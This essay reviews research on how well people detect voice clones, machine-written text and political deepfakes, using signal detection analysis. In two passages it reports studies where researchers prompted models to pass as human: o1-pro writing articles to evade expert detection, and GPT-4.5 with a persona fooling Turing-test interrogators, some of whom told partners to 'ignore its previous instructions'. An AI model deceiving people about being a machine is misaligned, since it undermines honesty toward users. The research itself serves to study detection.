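Listeners caught flow-matching fakes slightly more often than fakes from the older sequence-to-sequence models, so a newer method is not necessarily more convincing. Müller works for Resemble AI, one of the companies whose voices were in the commercial group.

The average has probably stayed steady because two opposite changes offset each other. Listeners now seem to catch older kinds of synthetic speech more often, whether through familiarity or suspicion, while newer kinds fool them. In 2021, a system based on Tacotron 2 was among the hardest to detect, and listeners were right only 50 to 60% of the time. By 2026, the sequence-to-sequence family, which includes Tacotron 2, was among the easier ones to detect, though the voices and versions may differ.

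The automatic detector was right 94.5% of the time in 2026 and at least 83.7% on every family. Müller and Choong describe its accuracy as stable, compared with 95.5% in 2021. However, the 2021 paper attributes its detector's 95% to a flaw in the test set, where the amount of silence in a clip revealed whether it was fake. Once the researchers trimmed the silence from the start and end of the clips, their more advanced detector did about as well as people. The 2026 detector's large lead may therefore be a real advance, but may also depend on how closely the test clips resembled its training data, part of which was internal.

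### Clones of particular people

A clone made to deceive usually has to pass for a specific person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and played 304 listeners pairs of clips with different words. Listeners judged whether the same person was speaking in both clips, without knowing that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs from the same real speaker, 83% of pairs of a real speaker and their clone, and 11% of pairs from two real people with similar voices.

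These were strangers' voices, so the result does not show that a parent would accept a clone of their child. Knowing a voice well might help a listener notice flaws in a clone, or it might lead them to hear what they expect. In the study by Groh and colleagues, which used the familiar voices of presidents, listeners did better than chance from sound alone, though worse than with video.

Barrington and colleagues then asked 300 other people whether single clips were real or AI-generated. On average, participants were right 64% of the time, close to the pooled 62% that Diel and colleagues found for audio. In the study by Ivory and colleagues, 172 young adults judged clones made with the same ElevenLabs tool and did little better than guessing. The next table puts the studies on one scale, with fakes as the target.

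| Study | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2021 game | 73% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Mai and colleagues | 73% | 32% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71% | 36% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 0.73 | +0.09 |
| Ivory and colleagues | 51% | 44% | 0.20 | +0.07 |

Differences between the recordings probably explain much of the gap between the last two rows. In the clips Ivory and colleagues used, every speaker read a set sentence, and Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and background noise. Some of Barrington and colleagues' clips came from people answering open questions. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 76.7% for these unscripted answers and 56.7% for scripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so length may explain some or all of the difference.

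Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who suspect a caller's voice is cloned should ask open-ended questions and keep the conversation going. That is plausible, but they generated the cloned speech from transcripts of what real people had said and did not test live conversations.

People detect synthetic speech much better when they can compare it with a real recording. In the study by Mai and colleagues, listeners were right 70% of the time with single clips, but they picked the fake 86% of the time when they heard real and synthetic versions of the same sentence. Signal detection theory predicts only about 78% for pairs from the single-clip score. The extra accuracy probably comes from using the same words and speaker in both clips, so that the synthesis is the main difference. Someone who answers a suspicious call can't make this comparison because they have no matching recording.

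### Scam calls

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of 16 invented scam calls to 22 American listeners. Two men and two synthetic voices read the same scripts, about bank accounts, taxes and prizes, in calm and urgent versions. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which the researchers describe as reliably worse than guessing.

That description is doubtful, because listeners could also answer "uncertain" and the researchers counted this as an error. If a quarter of the answers had been "uncertain" and the rest guesses, the score would have been exactly 37.5%. The researchers' estimate of d', about zero, is more informative. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight synthetic clips and five of the eight human ones. The study used only four voices, so the result may depend heavily on how the two men read their scripts and on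 which two synthetic voices the researchers chose.

### Does skill with faces carry over to voices?

Ivory and colleagues asked the same people to judge 40 faces and 40 voices. Their average d' was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. People who did well with faces did only slightly better than others with voices. Scores on one task accounted for 2% of the variation in the other, and the link narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Ivory and colleagues conclude that detection skill may be specific to each medium and advise courts and police not to assume that expertise transfers.

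The advice is sensible, but the evidence for separate skills is weak. With 20 real and 20 synthetic voices and performance near chance, luck alone would give people's d' scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the observed figure was 0.45. Most of the differences between people on the voice task were therefore noise, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between the two skills. A test with many more voices, or easier ones, would have a better chance of finding it.

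### What listeners listen for

Listeners tend to treat imperfection as a sign of a human speaker. In the scam-call study by Bhatti and colleagues, listeners often mentioned filler words, hesitations and pauses, and some distrusted voices that were very smooth or crisp. But the scripts for the human and AI voices included the same "uh" and "um", so listeners could not use fillers to tell them apart. Listeners also took a flat delivery as a sign of AI, but some of the human readers were monotone.

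Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues named inflection, the rise and fall of the voice, more often than any other cue. In the study by Ivory and colleagues, people who relied on inflection answered "real" more often but were no more accurate. Those who reported listening for breathing were slightly more accurate, even though Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from the clips. Ivory and colleagues tested eight cues, so this may well be a chance finding. In Barrington and colleagues' study, the worst performers named breathing as often as inflection, but the best performers did not.

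People may also hear differences between real and synthetic voices without using them to tell the two apart. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark the passages that sounded artificial in 20 clips. They report below-chance detection of fully synthetic speech, but they scored listeners by the share of 0.2-second slices they marked. A listener who marked one brief passage in an entirely synthetic clip would score close to zero despite having suspected it. The listeners' ratings of qualities such as how mechanical a voice sounded are more revealing, because they varied with whether the speech was synthetic.

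Background noise seems to mislead people because it often accompanies real recordings. Every listener in Barrington and colleagues' study correctly judged six clips, all genuine, which contained audible noise, mouth clicks and "ums". Across the full set, however, the amount of noise had no significant effect on accuracy. Noise comes from the room, the microphone or the phone line, so it is not a reliable sign of a real voice. A fraudster can add street sounds to a clone, and a genuine caller may be somewhere quiet.

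Accent also misleads people. Many presume that AI cannot produce a convincing accent, so they take an accent as strong evidence that a person is real, according to research that Ivory and colleagues cite. In an experiment described in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, people thought a video of a witness was more likely to be a deepfake when the witness had a British accent than an Indian one, although both versions were deepfakes.

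Accent can help listeners recognise a clone if they know how the speaker normally sounds. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners found that clones of the accented speakers resembled their originals less than clones of the standard speakers did. Clones were also easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speech, which suggests that cloning had removed some of the accent. A listener who didn't know the speaker would have nothing to compare the clone's accent with.

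## Can readers tell machine-written text from human writing?

Most readers do little better than guessing when they judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text, but a few are almost always right. Diel and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 52% for text, which is typical of most readers. In the best-known test of the more accurate readers, five people who often used language models for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one.

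Text gives people fewer clues than a recording does. A deepfake video imitates a real recording, so a poor one may show a blurred mouth or have a metallic voice. A typed sentence looks the same whether a person or a machine wrote it, and human writers differ widely in style and content.

Authorship is also a separate question from truth, and *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) tested readers on both, using text from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Participants recognised 58.6% of the false machine-written items as machine-written, but only 44.6% of the true ones. They judged truth more accurately, at 75.1% for the false items and 65.8% for the true ones. Readers may partly treat falsehood as a sign of machine writing, which would help accurate machine-written text pass as human.

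### Cues that readers share and get wrong

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, paid 780 crowdworkers to read five passages each. The passages were stories, local news or recipes, cut off soon after 100 words, and about half came from OpenAI's GPT-2 or its larger successor, GPT-3. Readers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. In the GPT-3 experiments, they judged about 36% of the machine-written passages and 35% of the human ones to be machine-written. They were therefore unable to tell the two apart (d' of about zero) and tended to answer "human" (criterion of about +0.4).

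In a sample of their explanations, readers mentioned form, such as spelling and tone, about twice as often as content. They also interpreted the same features in opposite ways, with some attributing spelling errors to a careless human and others to an incompetent machine. Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training with new readers. The most effective, which used three practice passages with explained answers, raised accuracy to only 55%.

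In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) studied the cues people use to identify AI-written text. They ran six experiments with 4,600 participants, using self-descriptions from professional, dating and Airbnb profiles. Accuracy in the three main experiments was 50 to 52%, and neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback changed it much. Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than if they had guessed independently, so they must have relied on some of the same cues, which must have been of little use.

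A statistical comparison found that participants tended to see grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, although all three were more common in human-written profiles. They associated first-person language and mentions of family with human authors, but neither was a reliable sign. The generated profiles did have detectable flaws. A separate group of crowdworkers marked profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, and a simple rule based on those marks identified the source correctly 58.8% of the time.

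Jakesch and colleagues then trained software to predict participants' verdicts and used it to choose generated profiles that would seem human. New participants called 65.7% of these profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written. With machine-written text as the target, the hit rate is 34.3% and the false alarm rate 48.3%, which gives a d' of about −0.4. Viewers of StyleGAN2 faces also scored below zero, but researchers could only suggest explanations for that result, whereas Jakesch and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by exploiting cues they had measured.

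### Readers who know the style

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 articles from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers judged the 300 articles in five rounds, each with 30 human-written and 30 machine-written articles, and explained each verdict in a paragraph. They received no training or feedback.

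In the first round, nine freelancers read articles written by humans and by GPT-4o. Four of them never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, for a d' of about 0.1. The other five, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, often used language models for writing and editing. On average, they caught 92.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, for a d' of about 3.3.

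Only the experts continued to the later rounds, which tested other models and two ways of disguising the text. One added a paraphrasing step. For the other, the researchers compiled the experts' lists of clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, to write articles that readers using the guidebook would not recognize as machine-written.

| Source of the machine articles | Average expert's hit rate | Average expert's false alarm rate | Majority vote's hit rate |
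|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-pro, told to evade detection | 74% | 7% | 100% |

By majority vote, the experts labeled every human article correctly and mistook only one machine article, written by o1-pro, for human writing. Of the automatic detectors tested, only the commercial product Pangram did about as well. Paraphrasing did not help machine articles pass as human. The experts cited typical AI vocabulary more often for paraphrased GPT-4o articles than for the originals (88% of explanations versus 69.8%), perhaps because the rewording introduced more of it.

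One of the five expert readers did much worse on o1-pro's articles than the averages suggest. This reader caught 93% of the paraphrased articles, but only 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of those written to evade detection. The reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The other four readers caught between 87% and 100% of the articles written to evade detection.

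Voting worked well partly because the experts looked for different things. One noticed that models often named people Emily or Sarah, another focused on whether quotations sounded natural, and a third on how the article flowed. If five readers each miss 7% of machine-written articles and their errors are independent, a majority will miss the same article only about 0.3% of the time.

The experts' explanations mentioned these cues most often:

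| Cue | Share of explanations | What experts associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "vibrant" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Repeated patterns, such as "not only … but also" and lists of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Almost no errors |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing with little surprise or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Formal quotes that sound like the rest of the article |
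| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |

Both experts and non-experts paid attention to vocabulary, but experts knew which words the models overused, while non-experts suspected any unusual or "fancy" word. Non-experts expected people to write more correctly than machines, when the reverse was true. They took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to flag many human-written articles. Even the experts' cues could mislead, because people also use "crucial" and "delve".

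One expert's judgment that an article is machine-written is much weaker evidence than the experts' majority vote. Across all five rounds, the average expert caught 87% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. If one article in ten were machine-written, only about 63% of the articles that expert flagged would be machine-written. The majority vote wrongly flagged none of 150 human articles, but with a sample of that size, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%.

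### Why results range from chance to near-perfect

The next table gives the main results as approximate d' values so that they can be compared. The values for pairs are adjusted for the extra evidence that a second text provides.

| Readers | Material | Correct | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: crowdworkers | GPT-3 passages of about 100 words | 50% | 0.0 |
| Jakesch and colleagues: online participants | Short profiles | 50–52% | 0.0–0.1 |
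| Russell and colleagues: non-experts | GPT-4o articles | 52% | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues: experts | The same GPT-4o articles | 95% | 3.3 |
| Milička and colleagues: no feedback | Pairs of Czech passages of about 100 words | 55% | 0.2 |
| Milička and colleagues: feedback | The same kind of pairs | 65% | 0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues: language-technology specialists | Mostly pairs, in nine languages | 88% | 1.6 |

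The reader's experience explains the largest gap. The two groups in Russell and colleagues' study read the same articles, so length, genre and the model cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Expertise in a subject does not make up for unfamiliarity with how models write. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026. In one, 20 experienced surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words from their own field and correctly judged whether a human or a model had written them 54% of the time. In another, medical-school admissions readers were 56% accurate on personal statements.

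General use of AI doesn't seem to be enough either. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 Czech speakers and found that those who used AI more often were no more accurate. Russell and colleagues' experts had used models specifically for writing, and had probably read and corrected a great deal of their output. That experience may be what matters. Russell's team began with one outstanding reader and recruited four others with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which supports the idea, but five people are too few to show how common the skill is among regular users.

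Familiarity with the supposed human author can also help. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students in a small writing class correctly identified whether each of 14 comments came from their instructor or an AI system. Students in an operating systems course were correct about 70% of the time. The study suggests that the writing students may have known their instructor's style better.

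Longer texts should make detection easier, but only for readers who know what to look for. If each 100 words gave a reader independent evidence with a d' of 0.5, 900 words would give a d' of 1.5, because d' grows with the square root of the number of independent pieces of evidence. More text doesn't help a reader whose d' starts at zero, and the non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study had a d' close to zero even with complete articles.

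Genre and language affect specialists' accuracy too. For *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), Wang, Xing and colleagues recruited 19 students and researchers in language technology to judge text in their native languages. They averaged 87.6% accuracy, with results ranging from 50.1% on tweets in Arabic dialects to 100% on some news. On Vietnamese text, accuracy was 80.3% for news and 50.7% for Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contain so much of it. Most of these results come from one reader per dataset, so they partly reflect that person's ability. Poetry can also mislead readers. In an experiment cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), their accuracy on poems was only 46.6%.

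Feedback has had mixed results. In the experiment by Milička and colleagues, participants who learned the right answer after each pair averaged 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Participants without feedback tended to assume that the easier passage to read was the human one, and feedback weakened this tendency. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, accuracy was only 51.2% even with feedback. Their participants saw one profile at a time, so they could not use the corrections to compare how a person and a machine had handled the same material.

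Ramos's confidence intervals also make the literature look more uniformly negative than it is. Only two of the review's 24 estimates for text were clearly above 50%, but Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, however many texts each had judged. Under that method, two raters with a perfect score get an interval of 34% to 100%. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme were 97% and 99% accurate at identifying machine-written statements, yet their result does not count as clearly above chance.

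### Conversations with a machine

In a conversation, people can ask questions instead of judging a finished text. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test of this kind, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 of these games with 284 participants, some psychology students and others recruited online. The interrogator chatted with both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes.

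The researchers gave some models only background information about the game and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Other models also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

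| Machine | All games | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human well over half the time, so they were detecting a real difference but misreading it, as viewers of StyleGAN2 faces did. The persona roughly doubled how often GPT-4.5 was picked, much as informal language helped o1-pro deceive one of Russell and colleagues' experts. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the result shows what a well-prepared system can do, not what people typically encounter.

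Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Rarer tactics worked better, such as saying something bizarre or telling the partner to ignore its previous instructions. Interrogators most often justified their verdicts by the partner's language style, but they were more accurate when they noticed that a partner did not know something an AI system would know.

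The GPT-4o result suggests that interaction can help untrained people detect machine-written text. Interrogators picked the human over GPT-4o in 79% of games, a d' of about 1.1, whereas non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study could barely distinguish GPT-4o's articles from human ones. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and the model had little guidance on how to seem human in conversation.

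People also identify mach ­ine-written text more accurately when they know they might encounter it. In a study of 21 women that Ramos reviewed, participants identified their chat partner correctly 85% of the time when they knew it might be an AI system and 52% of the time when they didn't know this. Jones and Bergen's interrogators always knew that one partner was a machine. Their games were in English, with participants in the United States, but *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has since passed a Turing test in Finnish.

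### Edited text and current models

Many people now use a model to polish their drafts, so a text often has no single author. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) studied such writing by giving all its writers the same chatbot and warning some of them that detection software would check the result. Across 1,999 pairs of texts, 251 judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54.1% of the time. Their choices did not depend on how much of a text matched the chatbot's replies word for word. That measure doesn't count AI wording the writer had changed, so judges may still have responded to less obvious help from the chatbot.

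Light editing by a machine also leaves fewer traces for software to find. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a simple classifier distinguished fully machine-written text from human text with 93.4% accuracy, but machine-edited text from human text with only 69.8%. A detector built for edited text raised the second figure to 93.1%, so edited text still contains detectable traces.

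*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used current AI models as the readers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. The leading models did worst when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the prose. In a smaller sample, they recognised 77% to 81% of that prose as machine-written, compared with at least 96% accuracy in every other case. Some edits were very light (in one set, the median was 2% of words changed), so readers could reasonably disagree about whether those texts count as machine-written.

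These results show that text from recent models still differs from human writing, often in ways that the detecting models could describe and quote, but not that people notice the differences. Russell and colleagues used articles from models released in 2024, so it remains unclear whether their experts would do as well with current models. There is some reason for doubt, because one of the five experts became almost useless when tested on a new model.

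*StoryScope* (2026) compared human and machine-written fiction by narrative features and found that software could still tell the two apart after edits to the style. Experts who look for words such as "delve" and "tapestry" may therefore also need to learn a machine's typical choices of plot and character.

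## Does wanting something to be true change the verdict?

People accept political news and video more readily when it suits their side. It is less clear whether they do so because they want it to be true, since people often already expect what they would welcome. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar’s Dividend* describes a fake recording from September 2023 in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the country's election. An opponent might have believed it because they wanted to see him disgraced (desirability bias) or because they already thought him dishonest (confirmation bias).

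### Wanting and expecting

Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separated bias towards what people want to be true from bias towards what they already believe. Before the 2016 presidential election, they asked Americans which candidate they wanted to win, and had them mark on a slider which one they thought would win. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people whose two answers matched and people whose answers differed. Of the 811 people analysed, 314 wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to, and 91 wanted Clinton but expected Trump. Each participant then read a short passage about national polls, randomly chosen to favour one candidate, and marked the slider again. For a Trump supporter who expected Clinton to win, a poll favouring Trump was welcome but contradicted their forecast, so the first bias would lead them to give it more weight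 and the second to give it less.

People moved their forecasts further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. They also moved further when the polls contradicted their forecast, which is the reverse of confirmation bias. The second result was probably an artefact, because many people started out almost certain and had little room on the slider to become more so. Among the 370 participants who started out less sure, the median move was 3.1 points after welcome polls and 0.7 after unwelcome ones. Confirming and contradicting polls produced nearly equal moves, of 1.8 and 2.0 points.

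This is good evidence that wishes can matter separately from expectations, although a difference of 2.4 points on a 100-point slider is small. The result does not fully rule out a difference in beliefs as the explanation. For example, Trump supporters who thought pollsters were biased against him had a reason to take a poll in his favour more seriously than one against him. The experiment also concerned a forecast, and nobody had to decide whether the polls were genuine.

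Wanting to be right can also make it hard to distinguish confirmation bias from a preference for welcome news. Tappin and colleagues discuss a study in which people who strongly believed in man-made climate change responded more to news of faster warming than to news of slower warming. That looks like confirmation bias, but the bad news may also have been welcome because it vindicated their concern.

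Scientific American's commentary *Why Are Deepfakes So Effective?* argued that deepfakes work because people often want them to be true, an effect called desirability bias. The commentary relied on examples, and neither of the two main ones was a deepfake. One was unaltered footage of a high school student facing a tribal elder, which viewers interpreted in opposite ways, and the other was a crude edit that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. The commentary also cited a study in which more than 3,000 adults judged fake images, but that study reported confirmation bias rather than desirability bias.

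### Biased or not thinking?

Pennycook and Rand (2019) concluded that failing to stop and think explains susceptibility to false news better than partisan bias does. In their study, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that tempt the reader towards a quick wrong answer, were better at telling true headlines from false ones, whether or not the headlines suited their politics.

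Both explanations can be correct, though, because they concern different quantities in signal detection terms. Failing to think should lower sensitivity (d') for all items. Partisan bias should change the criterion (c), so that a viewer needs more evidence to call a clip fake when it is welcome than when it is unwelcome. The table shows the errors of two invented viewers. The first is partisan and has the same sensitivity for both kinds of clip, while the second is impartial but careless.

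| Viewer and clips | d' | c | Fakes accepted as real | Genuine clips called fake | Correct, if half are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan viewer, welcome clips | 1.0 | +0.4 | 46% | 18% | 68% |
| Partisan viewer, unwelcome clips | 1.0 | −0.4 | 18% | 46% | 68% |
| Careless viewer, all clips | 0.5 | 0.0 | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The partisan viewer is right equally often about welcome and unwelcome clips, so overall accuracy would not reveal the bias. A test with only fakes would wrongly suggest that disliking a message makes this viewer better at detecting fakes, because the viewer catches 82% of the unwelcome ones and 54% of the welcome ones.

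Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, used this method to reanalyse Pennycook and Rand's data from about 3,400 people. They confirmed that more reflective people had a higher d'. But readers also leaned more towards "fake" when a headline went against their politics. The published effect sizes imply that this lean was about twice as strong as it was for welcome headlines, while d' was only about 15% lower.

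More reflective people showed as much partisan bias as everyone else. This counts against the hope that careful thought removes the bias, and against the theory that clever people are more biased because they are better at finding reasons to believe what suits them.

Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2024), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, likewise found that people believed statements more when the statements matched their politics. They also found a positive but unreliable link between reflection and the ability to tell true from false, so the evidence for an effect is more consistent for partisanship than for reflection.

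However, these results do not show that readers' wishes caused the change in criterion. Batailler and colleagues point out that the same pattern would appear if people simply treated claims that fit their existing beliefs as more likely to be true. Headlines that suit a reader's politics are usually both welcome and expected. Tappin and colleagues separated the two, but neither of these studies did. Participants also judged the accuracy of written claims, so the results may not fully apply to judging whether a video is authentic.

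A change in c can also arise in more than one way. A viewer may demand less evidence before accepting a welcome clip, or may give more weight to whatever makes it look genuine. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, participants gathered evidence about whether they were in a desirable or an undesirable state. They stopped sooner, and on weaker evidence, when they concluded that the state was desirable. In a computational model, this was explained by both a head start for the welcome conclusion and a greater weight on evidence in its favour. More evidence would eventually overcome a head start, but it would not correct the unequal weighting. If people judge clips in the same way, telling them to look longer at a welcome clip may not help much.

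### Partisan verdicts on political video

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger ran two experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020, one of which asked participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Party affected their verdicts on authentic clips more than on deepfakes, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Only 20% of Democrats believed genuine leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president, compared with 50% of Republicans. Among Republicans, 81% believed a real clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against Covid-19, compared with 58% of Democrats.

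These differences are large. If Democrats and Republicans were equally sensitive, their criteria would have to differ by about 0.8 for the Obama clip and 0.7 for the Trump clip. The partisan viewer's two criteria in the table above are also 0.8 apart.

A change in criterion alone would not explain why the effect was larger for authentic clips. In the table, the partisan viewer accepts 28 percentage points more of the welcome clips than of the unwelcome ones, whether the clips are genuine or fake. If d' were also 1.2 for welcome clips and 0.8 for unwelcome ones, the difference would be 34 points for genuine clips and 21 points for fakes. Batailler and colleagues found that people judging headlines had both a more lenient criterion and a slightly higher d' for news that suited their politics.

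The higher d' may come from what people have already seen. Republicans were probably more likely than Democrats to have seen the Obama footage, and Batailler and colleagues found that readers are more inclined to judge a headline real if they have seen it before. Viewers who recognise a clip from the news can accept it without wanting it to be true. This explanation would also fit the smaller effect for deepfakes, which were probably less familiar to both parties.

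A more recent survey seems to show no effect of political party. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, showed 632 Americans one video each, either real or AI-generated, for or against an invented ballot measure on housing assistance. Participants learned only afterwards that the video might have been a deepfake. Of those who saw a deepfake, 16.4% identified it, and the rate was between 15% and 19% among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

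Similar detection rates in each party are weak evidence against partisan or desirability bias. Amacher and colleagues chose a topic they thought would not provoke strong feelings, so participants had little reason to wish a video real or fake. They also assigned videos for and against the measure at random, so if people caught more unwelcome deepfakes and fewer welcome ones, the two effects would tend to cancel out within each party. For instance, the partisan viewer in the table catches 68% of fakes overall, and so would a viewer from the opposing party with the opposite preferences.

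The experiment could have tested for such a bias, because participants said how they would vote before they watched. Amacher and colleagues list as a research question whether people detect deepfakes better when they disagree with the argument, but their published results do not separate the videos participants agreed with from those they opposed. The comparison would also have been imprecise, because only about a hundred people per party watched a deepfake if the groups were of similar size.

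The participants also showed little sign of being able to detect the fakes. Across all the videos, 19.3% of answers were "deepfake". If half the participants saw a real video, about 22% of that half must have called it a deepfake, more than the 16.4% of people shown a fake who correctly identified it.

### Can plausibility explain the pattern?

A clip's plausibility can matter more than party. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, the deepfake people detected least often, at 21%, was a short clip of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan. The one they detected most often, at 89%, showed Trump announcing his resignation before the election. Viewers could doubt the resignation without any skill at judging video, because they would have heard the news elsewhere. The clips also differed in style and quality, so the 68-point gap does not measure the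 effect of plausibility alone.

Plausibility can also produce a partisan difference without any wishful thinking, because Democrats and Republicans have different ideas about what a politician is likely to do. Suppose a viewer has no preference about the outcome and wants only to be right as often as possible. If π is the probability they give, before watching, that the clip is fake, the best criterion is:

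c = (1/d') × ln[(1 − π)/π]

With a d' of 1, a viewer should set c at +0.4 if they think a clip has a 40% chance of being fake, and at −0.4 if they think the chance is 60%. The partisan viewer in the table uses these same two criteria, so a modest difference in expectations can produce the same errors as a strong preference. A Democrat who rejected the clip of Trump encouraging precautions may simply have thought it was out of character for him.

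If better fakes lower d' to 0.5 and the expectations stay at 40% and 60%, the formula gives best criteria of +0.8 and −0.8. The viewer then catches about 29% of the fakes they thought plausible and 86% of those they thought implausible, compared with 54% and 82% before. People tend to rely more on their expectations when they can learn less from the clip. More convincing deepfakes could therefore widen partisan disagreement about what is real, even if people became no more partisan.

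Viewers may also care more about avoiding one mistake than the other. Someone might think it worse to believe a smear against a politician they admire than to dismiss a true report. The best criterion then depends on the ratio of the two costs as well:

c = (1/d') × ln[(1 − π)/π × (cost of rejecting a genuine clip)/(cost of accepting a fake)]

With even odds and a d' of 1, a viewer who considers rejecting a genuine clip 1.5 times as bad as accepting a fake should again set c at +0.4. This is a kind of motivation, but it need not distort the viewer's beliefs, because they could say "real" while knowing that the clip had a considerable chance of being fake. When human raters prefer AI answers that agree with their own opinions, the cause is similarly uncertain.

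### A design that could separate them

Researchers could adapt Tappin and colleagues' approach. Before showing any clips, they would ask participants how likely an event was and whether learning that it had happened would please them. They would recruit enough people whose expectations differed from their hopes, such as supporters of a senator who suspect she took a bribe but hope she did not. Each participant would then judge several clips, some genuine and some fake.

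The genuine and fake clips should have the same content, so that what the fakes show is no harder to believe. This is possible because Amacher and colleagues made AI-generated counterparts of real videos. The researchers could then calculate d' and c separately for four kinds of clip: welcome and expected, welcome and unexpected, unwelcome and expected, and unwelcome and unexpected. If people leaned further towards "real" for welcome clips than for equally expected unwelcome ones, plausibility could not easily explain the difference.

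However, people who expect the worst of their own side may differ from other supporters in other ways, such as how closely they follow the news. A stronger version would assign preferences at random. Participants could judge footage of strangers in a contest, with each participant receiving a bonus if a contestant chosen for them at random had won. Those hoping for different winners would have the same expectations on average, so a difference in their criteria would have to come from the bonus. Paying them for correct verdicts would also help, because some people may call an unwelcome clip fake to show their support without believing that it is fake. But a small bonus is a poor substitute for years of party loyalty, so a null result would be weak evidence about politics.

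### The liar's dividend

When people reject genuine but unwelcome clips, the person shown in them can benefit. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019. If desirability bias helps a fake scandal spread among a politician's opponents, it should also help the politician's supporters believe a false denial. In the table, the partisan viewer who accepts 46% of welcome fakes also rejects 46% of unwelcome genuine clips.

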